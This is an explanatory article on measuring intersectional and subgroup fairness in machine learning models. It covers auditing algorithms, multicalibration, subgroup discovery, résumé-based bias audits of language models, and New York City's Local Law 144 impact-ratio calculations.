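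50% + 2 × (share × gap).

For Black men, share × gap is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125, which gives the 75%. (For a group that the model accepts less often than average, the rule predicts refusal for its members.)

Kearns and colleagues use this connection to prove that auditing for subgroup fairness is equivalent to *agnostic learning*, the task of finding a good prediction rule in a family of rules when none fits perfectly. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve that task efficiently in every case, even when the family contains only conjunctions.

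The hardness proof concerns the worst case. In real data, everyday methods such as logistic regression often find good prediction rules, and an auditor can use the same methods to look for badly treated groups. If the search finds one, anyone can check the result by measuring that group. But because of the hardness result, a search that finds nothing doesn't show that no such group exists.

### Training as a game

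Kearns and colleagues also train models to satisfy subgroup fairness, using a game between two programs. The learner wants accurate predictions, and the auditor wants to expose unfairness. In each round:

1. The learner trains a classifier that minimises its errors plus penalties for the groups the auditor has found so far.
2. The auditor looks at the average behaviour of all the classifiers trained so far and searches for the group with the largest share × gap.
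3. If that value is above γ, the learner must take the group into account in later rounds.

The game approaches a balance in which neither program can do better by changing its strategy. For each decision, the final model picks at random from all the learner's classifiers, so two people with identical records can get different results. That may be hard to defend to an applicant who was refused.

One version of the game is guaranteed to get close to the lowest possible error within a set number of rounds, provided that both programs can solve their search problems perfectly. This guarantee is of little practical use because the number is so large. With a dataset of about 2,000 records, getting within 0.05 of the lowest possible error with 95% confidence would take about 100 million rounds. In their experiments, Kearns and colleagues used a faster version that is guaranteed to converge eventually,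 but with no guaranteed limit on the number of rounds.

They tested it on Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities. The task was to predict whether a community was among the 30% with the most violent crime, so a false positive was a lower-crime community that the model labeled high-crime. The learner used all 122 features. The auditor used 18 related to race, such as the racial make-up of residents and the police force, and could define groups by any linear threshold on them.

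Most runs had settled by 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. When the auditor could find no unfairness, the model's error rate was about 21%. Allowing unfairness of up to 0.025 reduced the error rate to 12%. For comparison, a model that labels every community as lower-crime is wrong 30% of the time. An unfairness score of 0.025 could mean that a tenth of all communities are lower-crime and belong to a group whose false positive rate is 25 percentage points from the average.

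The game would be unnecessary if models that are fair on each attribute alone were usually fair for subgroups too. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* by comparing the game with an existing method that equalises false positive rates on one attribute at a time.

| Dataset | Records | Sensitive attributes | Prediction |
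|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | High violent crime |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | Passing the bar exam |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | Income of $50,000 or more |
| Student | 396 | 5 | Course performance |

The single-attribute method often left substantial unfairness between subgroups, and the game removed much of it with what the researchers call a mild loss of accuracy. But both studies measured fairness on the training records, so some of the disparities the game removed may have been noise, especially among the 396 students.

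### What the size weight buys

Multiplying by group size lets an auditor check a huge number of groups with a modest amount of data. Suppose ten yes-or-no attributes define 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups. For each one, the auditor wants to estimate the share of the whole population who belong to the group and get approved. With n people in the sample, the chance that one such estimate is off by more than 0.05 is at most 2e^(−2n × 0.05²). A *union bound* adds up this chance over all the groups:

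1,024 × 2e^(−2n × 0.05²) ≤ 0.05.

This holds once n reaches about 2,100. Doubling the number of groups adds only about 140 people, and a million groups would need about 3,500. The same reasoning extends to families with infinitely many groups, where the number of people needed depends on the *VC dimension*, the largest number of people that the family's rules can divide up in every possible way. For linear thresholds on 18 attributes, the VC dimension is 19.

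These estimates are too imprecise to judge a small group, however. If a group makes up 1% of the population, the share of the population who belong to it and get approved is between 0 and 0.01. An estimate that could be off by 0.05 can't distinguish a model that approves the whole group from one that approves none of it. A sample of 2,100 people would include only about 21 members of the group. Estimating the group's approval rate to within 5 percentage points by the same method would take about 2,100 members, which means sampling about 210,000 people.

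Himmelreich and colleagues object that the weight sets a lower standard for small groups. With γ at 0.01, a group that makes up half the population triggers a violation when its gap exceeds 2 points, but a group with a 5% share triggers one only when its gap exceeds 20 points. A group with a share below 1% can never trigger one, however large its gap. Since datasets tend to under-represent disadvantaged people, the weight may remove protection from the groups that fairness rules are meant to protect.

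They also argue that the weight discourages data collection. In their example, a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for one group, a disparity of 0.7. If the group is 1% of the data, its score is 0.007. If the company collects more data on the group until the group is 20% of the total, the score rises to 0.14 (the paper misprints this as 0.014). With a tolerance of 0.01, the same model would pass before the company collected the data and fail afterwards.

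The statistical reply is that some allowance for size is unavoidable, because nobody can reliably estimate the rate of a tiny group. That is a reason to report the result as unknown rather than to declare the model fair. An auditor could keep the weighted search and publish a list of the groups that were too small to assess.

The objection about data collection has a better answer, because Kearns and colleagues define a group's share as its share of the population. An auditor who knows that Black women are 4% of applicants can test as many of them as possible and still use a weight of 4%. The perverse incentive arises when the auditor takes the share from the dataset, which is easier.

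### A search that can prove it has finished

A search may miss the worst group. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with *mixed-integer optimisation*, a general technique for problems in which some choices are all-or-nothing, such as whether a group's definition includes "female". Given enough time, the software finds the best possible answer and proves that no better one exists.

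They apply it to subgroup fairness and to a related measure, *maximum subgroup discrepancy*, which the same team introduced in 2025. This measure compares a group's share of the people a model approves with its share of the people it refuses, and reports the largest difference over all conjunctions. In the lending example, Black women are 2.4% of approved applicants and 5.3% of refused ones, a difference of 2.8 points. Němeček and colleagues prove that

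difference in shares = (share × gap) / (overall approval rate × overall refusal rate).

For Black women, that is 0.007 / (0.45 × 0.55), or 0.028. The denominator is the same for every group, so the worst group is always the same under both measures. The objection to size weighting therefore also applies to maximum subgroup discrepancy, even though its definition has no explicit weight.

The researchers compared their search with GerryFair, the public software for Kearns and colleagues' method, on Californian census data. The new method consistently found groups with notably more unfairness when both searched for groups defined by linear thresholds. GerryFair could therefore certify a model as fair even though some group violates the tolerance. The new method could prove that it had found the worst conjunction, but it ran out of time before it could prove that it had found the worst group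 defined by a linear threshold.

The method starts training with no fairness constraints. Whenever it finds a promising model, it searches for a group that violates the tolerance, adds a constraint for that group alone, and continues. The dataset with the most groups had 12 sensitive attributes and 56,008,799 possible conjunctions, yet training needed constraints for about ten of them on average. No run on any dataset needed more than 47 constraints. Constraining the worst few groups apparently brings most of the others within the tolerance, probably because many groups overlap.

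The models were modestly less accurate than one trained without constraints. They met the tolerance almost exactly on their 10,000 training examples. On new people, the worst violation was slightly larger, but usually less than 1.5 times the tolerance. This difference gives a rough idea of how much measuring fairness on the training data understates violations.

The method suits small, readable models such as linear classifiers and short decision trees, but would be hard to apply to a large neural network. One advantage is that a conjunction describes a recognisable group, whereas a linear threshold on race, age and income may pick out parts of several groups, and it is hard to know what to do for the people it selects.

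### Can single-attribute results reveal subgroup disparities?

Sometimes an auditor has results by race and by sex but not for combinations. These marginal results still limit what the subgroup rates can be. Suppose the lender reveals how many people are in each subgroup, and how many applicants it approved of each race and each sex. Simple arithmetic gives these limits:

| Subgroup | Applicants | Possible selection rates |
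|---|---|---|
| Black women | 40 | 0% to 100% |
| Black men | 160 | 31% to 56% |
| White women | 400 | 39.5% to 49.5% |
| White men | 400 | 40.5% to 50.5% |

The limits are fairly narrow for the two large subgroups but give no information about Black women. To learn more, the auditor has to accept some risk of error or make assumptions.

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, prove bounds on subgroup disparity that hold with high probability and that an auditor can compute from marginal fairness and a few other statistics. They also identify conditions under which marginal results determine subgroup disparity exactly. For example, if race and sex are unrelated both among all applicants and among the approved ones, their separate effects multiply. A model that approves Black applicants at 90% of the overall rate and women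 at 80% of it must then approve Black women at 72% of it.

This calculation fails in the extreme example of Kearns and colleagues, where race and sex are unrelated in the population but closely tied among the people the classifier accepts. An auditor who has only marginal results can't check for such a tie. Molina and Loiseau also offer a rule of thumb for choosing which attributes to combine, so that a few intersections tighten the bounds.

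One definition measures probability over people, so a model counts as probably fair if only a small share of the population is likely to face more than a given amount of discrimination. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that this allows a few people to face severe discrimination. If Black women are 4% of applicants and the permitted share is 5%, the model could reject all of them and still count as probably fair.

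### Multicalibration

Subgroup fairness compares how often a model accepts or wrongly accepts people in different groups. *Multicalibration* requires the model's probabilities to be *calibrated* within each group. For example, among the people in a group to whom the model gives a 30% chance of repaying, about 30% should repay.

A model can be calibrated for a group and still wrong some of its members. Suppose half of a group will certainly repay, half certainly won't, and the lender's records show which is which. A model that gives everyone in the group a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole, but it fails the half who would repay. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, therefore require calibration within every group in a large family, which can include groups such as "Black women with steady jobs".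 For each group and each predicted value v, the true frequency among members who received that prediction must be within α of v. (The formal definition allows exceptions for a fraction α of each group.)

Their algorithm can start from any model, or from a prediction of 50% for everyone:

1. Sort predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%.
2. Look for a cell (the members of one group whose predictions are in one bin) where the average prediction differs from the true frequency by more than α.
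3. Shift all the predictions in that cell by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 100%.
4. Repeat until no such cell remains.

Suppose a model predicts a 60% chance of repayment for each of 50 Black women among a lender's 1,000 applicants, but 80% of the women repay. The algorithm raises their predictions to 80%. Some of these women may be over 60, so the change could leave predictions for older applicants miscalibrated. Fixing that could make another group's predictions miscalibrated, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends.

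It does end, because every correction lowers the average squared error. If e is the difference between a person's outcome and their prediction, and d is the average of e in the cell, then after the shift

average of (e − d)² = average of e² − d².

The error over the whole population therefore falls by the cell's share of the population times d². For the 50 women, that is 0.05 × 0.2², or 0.002. If every prediction starts at 50%, the average squared error starts at 0.25, and it cannot go below zero. If the algorithm only corrects cells that hold at least 1% of the population and are off by at least 10 points, each correction lowers the error by at least 0.01 × 0.1², or 0.0001, so there can be at most 2,500 corrections.

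By the same argument, multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. Each correction moves predictions closer to the truth, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the final squared error is at most slightly higher than the original model's. Unlike in subgroup fairness, the tolerance α is the same for every group, but the guarantee excludes groups below a minimum share of the population.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that multicalibration, like subgroup fairness, is computationally as hard as agnostic learning. It also needs a lot of data, because the algorithm chooses each correction after seeing the results of earlier ones and can end up fitting noise. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), the number of examples required grows roughly with the cube of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about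 eight times as much data, compared with four times at the usual 1/ε² rate. The paper also shows that measuring the multicalibration error of an existing model can be computationally harder than training a new multicalibrated one, which is a problem for outside auditors because they have to judge the model they are given.

Whether calibration is the right goal depends on the decision. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay–Sachs, a genetic disease that is more common among Ashkenazi Jews. A company that predicts people's risk shouldn't lower its predictions for Ashkenazi customers to match everyone else's, but it shouldn't rely on ancestry alone either. Multicalibration fits this case well but is a poor fit where past injustice affects the outcome itself. If discrimination has kept a group's salaries low and its members repay loans less often as a result, a multicalibrated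 model will accurately predict this and the lender will keep refusing them.

### Does multicalibration help in practice?

The largest deployment so far, at Meta, uses a method that doesn't require anyone to list the groups, described in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025). The method gives people's features and the existing model's predictions to a decision-tree algorithm, which looks for combinations of these where the model predicts too high or too low. It then corrects the predictions and repeats the process with the corrected ones until they no longer improve on data held back from training.

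The researchers tested the method on 11 public datasets, starting from logistic regression. They measured *multicalibration error*, the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group. The table shows the average reduction in this error for two sets of groups.

| Method | Very many groups, generated by combining features | A short list of protected groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
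| A rival method based on decision trees | 12% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression (ordinary calibration) | 10% | 16% |
| The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 1% | 36% |

The comparison in the first column favors MCGrad, because the researchers gave the rival method and the original algorithm only the short list of groups. On that list, the rival did nearly as well. MCGrad's benefit also depended on the amount of data. It cut the error by 93% on a dataset of 3.2 million people, but by only 4% on one of 30,000 and 3% on one of 11,000. The starting model, logistic regression, is also simple, so part of the improvement may come from adding decision trees of any kind.

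Meta's own systems provide a stronger test. On one platform, 27 models already used decision trees and *Platt scaling*, which adjusts all of a model's predictions with a single curve. In live trials, MCGrad did significantly better than this setup on 24 of the 27. On a second platform, it reduced log loss for 89% of 120 models. Calibration error rose by at least 8% in the worst-affected tenth of those models, apparently mostly because engineers had set up the training and test data inconsistently.

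Multicalibration is practical at very large scale. Tax and colleagues report that MCGrad, a multicalibration algorithm, makes over a million predictions per second across hundreds of models. But the results from Meta's own systems cover only overall performance, so they don't show whether predictions improved for small or disadvantaged groups.

In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) have since proved that the error of such methods on the training data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Their experiments confirm that the method has to stop early to avoid fitting noise, using held-out data to decide when.

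### Letting the data suggest the groups

All these methods need someone to choose the attributes that define the groups. *Subgroup discovery* instead sorts cases into clusters by patterns in the data, then checks how well the model does on each one. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tried this on a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They used a general-purpose image model to describe each image, added the heart model's prediction, and had an algorithm sort the images into 15 clusters. The table shows five of them. The true negative rate is the share of patients without an enlarged heart whom the model clears.

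| Cluster | What stands out | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | | 47% | 94% |
| A5 | The model predicts disease for nearly everyone | 98% | 2% |
| A0 | Men with a high body mass index | 10% | 95% |
| A10 | Pacemakers; X-rays taken from back to front | 77% | 76% |
| A4 | Support devices such as tubes; otherwise unexplained | 39% | 96% |
| A14 | Support devices such as tubes; otherwise unexplained | 15% | 98% |

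True positive rates ranged from 10% to 98% across the clusters, but only from 39% to 60% across 17 conventional groups, such as those based on sex, age, race or type of X-ray. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that subgroup discovery reveals larger gaps than conventional analysis.

Part of that difference arises because the algorithm used the model's predictions to form the clusters. If a cluster contains only patients the model scored highly, the model will catch nearly all the true cases in it and wrongly flag nearly everyone else, as in A5. A5 was also the only cluster whose AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, differed significantly from that of the remaining images. Cluster A0 is more useful, since it suggests that doctors shouldn't rely on the model to rule out an enlarged heart in heavy men.

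A search like this can easily produce false discoveries, so the researchers formed the clusters on one set of 22,263 images, without using the true diagnoses, and measured performance on a separate set of 22,281. They compared each cluster with all the other images and applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of comparisons. The true positive rate then differed significantly for 7 of the 15 clusters, compared with 6 of the 17 conventional groups, a much smaller advantage for the clusters than the ranges suggest.

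They also tested the search against a known answer by adding two artificial marks to the images, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. Each mark was more common in images of diseased patients. The model learned to rely on the marks, and the search correctly separated the images with neither mark, either one, or both.

The researchers compared the recorded characteristics of patients inside and outside each cluster to find out what its members had in common. This didn't always explain the results. Clusters A4 and A14 have similar descriptions, yet their true positive rates differ by 24 points. A hospital can still send X-rays from an unexplained cluster to a specialist.

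Finally, the researchers retrained the model to do better on A10, the cluster with the second-lowest accuracy, using membership in it as the group label. Balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) on X-rays with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the standard error of each figure is at least 3 percentage points, and the improvement could be due to chance.

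The clusters mostly reflected how technicians had taken the X-ray and what devices were visible. Sex was only mildly associated with some clusters, and the only ethnic category with a significant association was Pacific Islander, in cluster A10. The conventional analysis found a true positive rate of 60% for Black patients and 43% for white patients. A hospital that relied on the clusters alone could have missed that gap, so it would still need to record race and compare results by race directly.

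## How are intersecting identities tested in language models?

Language models such as GPT and Claude take text as input, so a tester can write the test cases, whereas an auditor of a lender's model can test it only on the people in the records. Putting four different names on one résumé creates four equally qualified applicants, and the tester can write as many test cases for Black women as for white men. A shortage of data on small subgroups therefore matters much less.

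Testing language models raises a new problem, because the text may not signal the identity the tester has in mind. A first name may suggest social class and age as well as race and sex, or the model may not associate it with any group.

### What signals identity in a prompt?

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four demographic signals in 14.8 million prompts that asked for advice on health, salaries or the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or sex. They also asked the models to guess the user's race. The last two columns show how often two of the models guessed "Black" when the signal was meant to indicate a Black user.

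| Signal | How the tester adds it | What else it can change | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated description | A note that the user is, for example, a Black man | Little, but it is less realistic | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| First name | A note with the user's name | Apparent class and age | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% |
| Dialect | Rewriting the request in African American Vernacular English | Grammar and formality | 9.7% | 14.5% |
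| Earlier conversation | Past chats by a member of the group | Topic and length | Under 2% | Under 2% |

(The ranges for names cover three different name lists.)

These guesses only roughly indicate what a model detects in a prompt. GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown" when a prompt had no signal, so it may tend to avoid guessing. A third model, OLMo 2, never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in the other models'. It apparently responded to the wording rather than to an inferred identity.

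The direction of the measured gap often depended on the signal used. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An auditor who relied on a single signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the gap's direction 32% of the time for race and 23% for sex.

Dialect has a further drawback for intersectional tests because it suggests that a user is Black without distinguishing women from men. Names can signal both race and gender, but they can also create a false intersectional effect. If the names a tester picks for Black women sound younger than the other names, a model that favours younger applicants will seem to favour Black women.

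Photographs have the same weakness. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji ran 13 experiments on four models for *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* and found that GPT-4o reliably judged people's competence and trustworthiness from their faces. Swapping a photograph of a white man for one of a Black woman therefore changes more than race and sex, even if both people reported their own identity. A tester needs many faces for each group so that these other differences average out.

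### A résumé audit, step by step

Résumé audits copy a method that economists use on human employers, who receive matching applications under different names. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, applied it to GPT-3.5 as follows:

1. They chose 20 entry-level jobs and downloaded 1,250 real résumés for each.
2. They built about 361,000 fictitious résumés by drawing work experience, education and skills at random from the real ones.
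3. They gave each résumé a random name typical of Black women, Black men, white women or white men, with equal numbers in each group.
4. They asked the model to score every résumé from 0 to 100 for the job.
5. They compared the groups' average scores, using a regression that also adjusts for the job, the state and the contents of the résumé.

Many audits instead put different names on identical copies of a résumé. Random assignment makes the groups similarly comparable here, because qualifications even out across some 90,000 résumés per group. With either method, the rest of the résumé must not suggest a different identity from the name. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine models on 620 résumés and found that the models could identify a candidate's cultural background perfectly when clues elsewhere in the text were prominent.

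The table shows each group's average score relative to white men.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.22 |
| Black | −0.30 | +0.38 |

Black men scored 0.30 points below white men, but Black women scored 0.16 above white women. The average racial gap was −0.07 points, which was not significant at the 5% level, so an auditor who checked race alone could have missed the penalty for Black men. Adding the separate effects of race and sex doesn't explain the pattern, because the gaps for Black men and white women, both relative to white men, sum to −0.08 for Black women, nearly half a point below their actual score.

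These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they matter near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with similar white men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass, white women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely, or about 14 fewer passes per 1,000 Black men.

The published version of the study also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models scored women higher, and most scored Black men below white men.

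### An earlier test with a different kind of model

In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) describe an experiment they published in 2024 that used three *embedding models*. These models turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. The researchers added 80 first names, 20 for each combination of race and sex, to 554 résumés, then selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each of 571 job descriptions.

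Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each pair of groups. White men's names did significantly better than Black men's in all 27. Black women's names did better than Black men's in 18, worse in four and about equally well in five.

Part of this may be because the models favoured familiar names. To reflect the US population, the researchers chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names. Familiarity can't explain why Black women did better than Black men, because the two groups' names were about equally common.

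Black men were still sometimes selected, even though they lost all 27 tests. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reanalysed the data for one model, looking at the top 50 places when Black and white men competed for each job. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher one averaged 0.76, and it was below the 80% rule's threshold of 0.8 in 55% of cases.

Those figures make the disparities look larger than they are, because each ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one, so chance alone pulls it below 1. If a coin flip decided each of the 50 places, the ratio would average about 0.81 and fall below 0.8 about 48% of the time. The typical disparity was modest, but some were extreme. The lowest ratio, 0.042, corresponds to 2 places for one group and 48 for the other, which chance would almost never produce.

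### Testing many attributes

Most résumé audits cover only race and sex. *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models using Confidence Disparities* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces WinoIdentity, a test that combines sex with ten other attributes, including age, disability, religion and body type. The test builds on an older set of sentences in which a model has to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, such as "The physician saw the nurse and called her to do the CPR."

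The test adds a description to one or both people, such as "the young nurse". There are 1,575 base sentences, two pronouns, 25 descriptions plus a version with none, and three ways of placing the description:

1,575 × 2 × 26 × 3 = 245,700 prompts.

Each prompt ends by asking whom the pronoun refers to, and the researchers read off the probability the model gives to each occupation as the next words. Their confidence score is

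probability of the right occupation − probability of the wrong one.

If the correct answer is "nurse" and the model gives it a probability of 70% and "physician" 10%, the score is the difference, 0.6. A score near zero means the model gives both answers similar probabilities, and a negative score means it gives the wrong answer a higher probability. The score can reveal differences that accuracy misses, since a model may choose correctly for two groups but by a much smaller margin for one.

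The researchers average the scores for each subgroup, such as old women, and report the largest difference. The table shows some of these differences for two of the five models, measured on sentences whose grammar allows only one answer.

| Attribute combined with sex | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (sex alone) | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Rich or poor | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Thin or fat | 0.25 | 0.39 |
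| Disability | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Heterosexual or gay | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Religion | 0.03 | 0.09 |

An audit limited to race and sex would have missed the largest gaps. But a small gap can be a sign of a bad model. Pythia, the weakest of the five models, had gaps below 0.15 for every attribute because its confidence was low for every group.

Some of the worst results were for women in jobs that men usually hold. When the right answer was a mechanic, Mistral's average confidence was −0.065 for women with no added description, −0.11 for transgender women and −0.24 for gay women. These numbers alone don't show a harm specific to gay women, because adding a description, even "white" or "cisgender", tended to lower confidence for everyone. To isolate the effect of being both gay and a woman, an auditor would have to compare the drop in confidence for gay women with the drop for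 gay men.

Khan and colleagues take the general fall in confidence as evidence that the models rely more on memorised patterns than on reasoning. Confidence may also have fallen because people rarely write phrases such as "the cisgender nurse". The researchers did try neutral words such as "relaxed", and Mistral's gap between the sexes stayed at about 0.17. That figure is an average over pairs of prompts, while the figures in the table compare the highest and lowest subgroups, so the two aren't fully comparable.

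### How many independent observations are there?

A tester can produce 10,000 prompts by combining ten names with 1,000 résumés, but has still sampled only ten names to learn how a model treats a group's names. If the model scores "Keisha" highly for a reason unrelated to race or sex, it may do so on every résumé.

Suppose the model's average score for a name is typically 2 points above or below the average for its group, and individual scores vary by another 10 points for other reasons. The standard error of the group's average is then

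√(2²/number of names + 10²/number of prompts).

| Names in the group | Résumés per name | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.64 points |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.63 points |
| 40 | 250 | 10,000 | 0.33 points |

The first 10,000 prompts carry about as much information as 250 independent observations. An auditor who treated them all as independent would calculate a standard error of only 0.10. If two such groups differed by 1 point, the auditor would place the gap about seven standard errors from zero, when it was really about one. Using four times as many names would halve the error, while using ten times as many résumés would barely reduce it. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) therefore used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex.

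The same applies to templates, the standard sentences into which testers insert identities. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found a larger average disparity for religion than for any other attribute, but the 40 pairs of prompts for religion came from only eight templates. The paper advises caution about this result.

As with the speech recognition data, an auditor can average each name's scores first, or use a regression that allows for differences between names and between templates. An and colleagues instead repeated their analysis on 500 random subsamples, each containing a fifth of the résumés. This shows that the result didn't depend on a few odd résumés, but it could still depend on a few odd names, since each subsample probably contained nearly all the names.

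Repeating a prompt can also make a small difference look very large. Researchers often divide the gap between two groups' average scores by the typical spread within a group to get Cohen's d, and treat 0.8 as large. If a model gives one name an average score of 81 and another 82, and repeated scores typically vary by half a point, d is 2. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, reports values above 2 and attributes them partly to the small variation between repeated scores.

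### What do the newest audits find?

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they created four pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. They asked each model whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview.

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, output "yes" 2.1 percentage points more often for white names than for Black names, and 1.9 points more often for men than for women. None of the later models significantly favoured white or male names. Most favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and most favoured women, by up to 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap for either race or sex.

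Gao and colleagues accounted for four pairs sharing each posting, but they resampled only postings, not names. Their confidence intervals therefore show how much the results might change with other jobs, but not with other names.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated candidates one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. The analysis allowed for differences between names and between the 12 basic profiles in each field. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant gap after correction for multiple testing.

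That doesn't establish equal treatment. In hiring, the models rated Black candidates 0.047 points higher than white ones on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), but the difference was not statistically significant after the correction. Extra hiring data made it unlikely that the models ranked Black candidates more than about 0.05 places lower, but the lending and triage data could not rule out penalties of that size.

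The study also shows that a ranking test can fail to measure bias when candidates differ only in name. The models ranked such candidates equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. But they also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties may only reflect the identical qualifications. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on candidates of varying quality, with names balanced across the quality levels. In these rankings, the models said without being asked that they were being tested for fairness only 2% of the time.

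### Why do the results differ?

| Study | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Score from 0 to 100 | Black women highest, Black men lowest |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | Similarity to a job description | White men always ahead of Black men |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Yes or no | White and male names favoured |
| Gao and colleagues | Later models | Yes or no | Black and female names favoured, or no clear gap |
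| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five newer models | Rating, yes or no, ranking | No significant gap after correction |

Results also differ across other audits. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one in which Black women received the least favourable advice and another in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women.

Gao and colleagues asked every model the same questions, so the change over time in their results is good evidence that the model matters. Developers may have caused the change by training newer models to avoid discrimination. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, and they suspect this kind of training is the reason. Embedding models measure similarity instead of answering questions, so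 they may have had less of this training, which could help explain Wilson and Caliskan's results.

But differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results. GPT-3.5 scored women higher when An and colleagues showed it full résumés and asked for a score, but turned them down more often when Gao and colleagues supplied short structured profiles and asked for a decision. The gaps were small enough that these differences in the task could plausibly have reversed the result. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two other résumé studies of a single version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found none.

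Vohra and Ravikiran found no sign of a reversal in which models favour minority candidates when rating people individually but penalise them when ranking people side by side. Their study was designed to test this popular theory. They also found that candidates gained about 0.11 places in the ranking just by being listed first, an effect at least comparable to any effect of race or sex. Auditors who don't shuffle the order could easily mistake this effect for bias.

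Which names are used may matter less if the list is long. Tonneau and colleagues took 50 names per group from each of three sources and got almost the same pattern of responses from all three. Vohra and Ravikiran used only five name pairs for each combination of race and sex, too few to say much about any one combination.

Gao and colleagues report race and sex separately, so their results could hide the pattern that An and colleagues found. Their data include all four groups, so they could check this without running another prompt.

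## What do laws and official rules ask auditors to do?

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the first laws to require bias audits of hiring software, and its audits must cover combinations of race and sex. The law applies to automated tools for screening job applicants or choosing staff for promotion. Since July 2023, employers using such a tool have needed an independent audit less than a year old. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool.

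### How the New York audit works

The city set out the calculations in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Auditors use the two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups that employers already report to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights laws. They produce one table by sex, one by race and ethnicity, and one for all 14 combinations. For each group, they calculate

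impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group in the table.

Suppose the people in the invented lending example were applying for jobs instead of loans, and the tool selected the same people for interview.

| Table | Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | 198 of 440 | 45% | 1.00 |
| Sex | Men | 252 of 560 | 45% | 1.00 |
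| Race | Black applicants | 90 of 200 | 45% | 1.00 |
| Race | White applicants | 360 of 800 | 45% | 1.00 |
| Combined | Black women | 11 of 40 | 27.5% | 0.56 |
| Combined | Black men | 79 of 160 | 49.4% | 1.00 |
| Combined | White women | 187 of 400 | 46.8% | 0.95 |
| Combined | White men | 173 of 400 | 43.3% | 0.88 |

The problem appears only in the combined table. The ratio is a form of statistical parity, so it doesn't account for who was qualified for the job.

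When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss disparities in who is later selected. If half of each group scores above the median, every ratio is 1.00, but an employer who interviews only the top tenth might interview 15% of one group and 5% of another, a ratio of 0.33.

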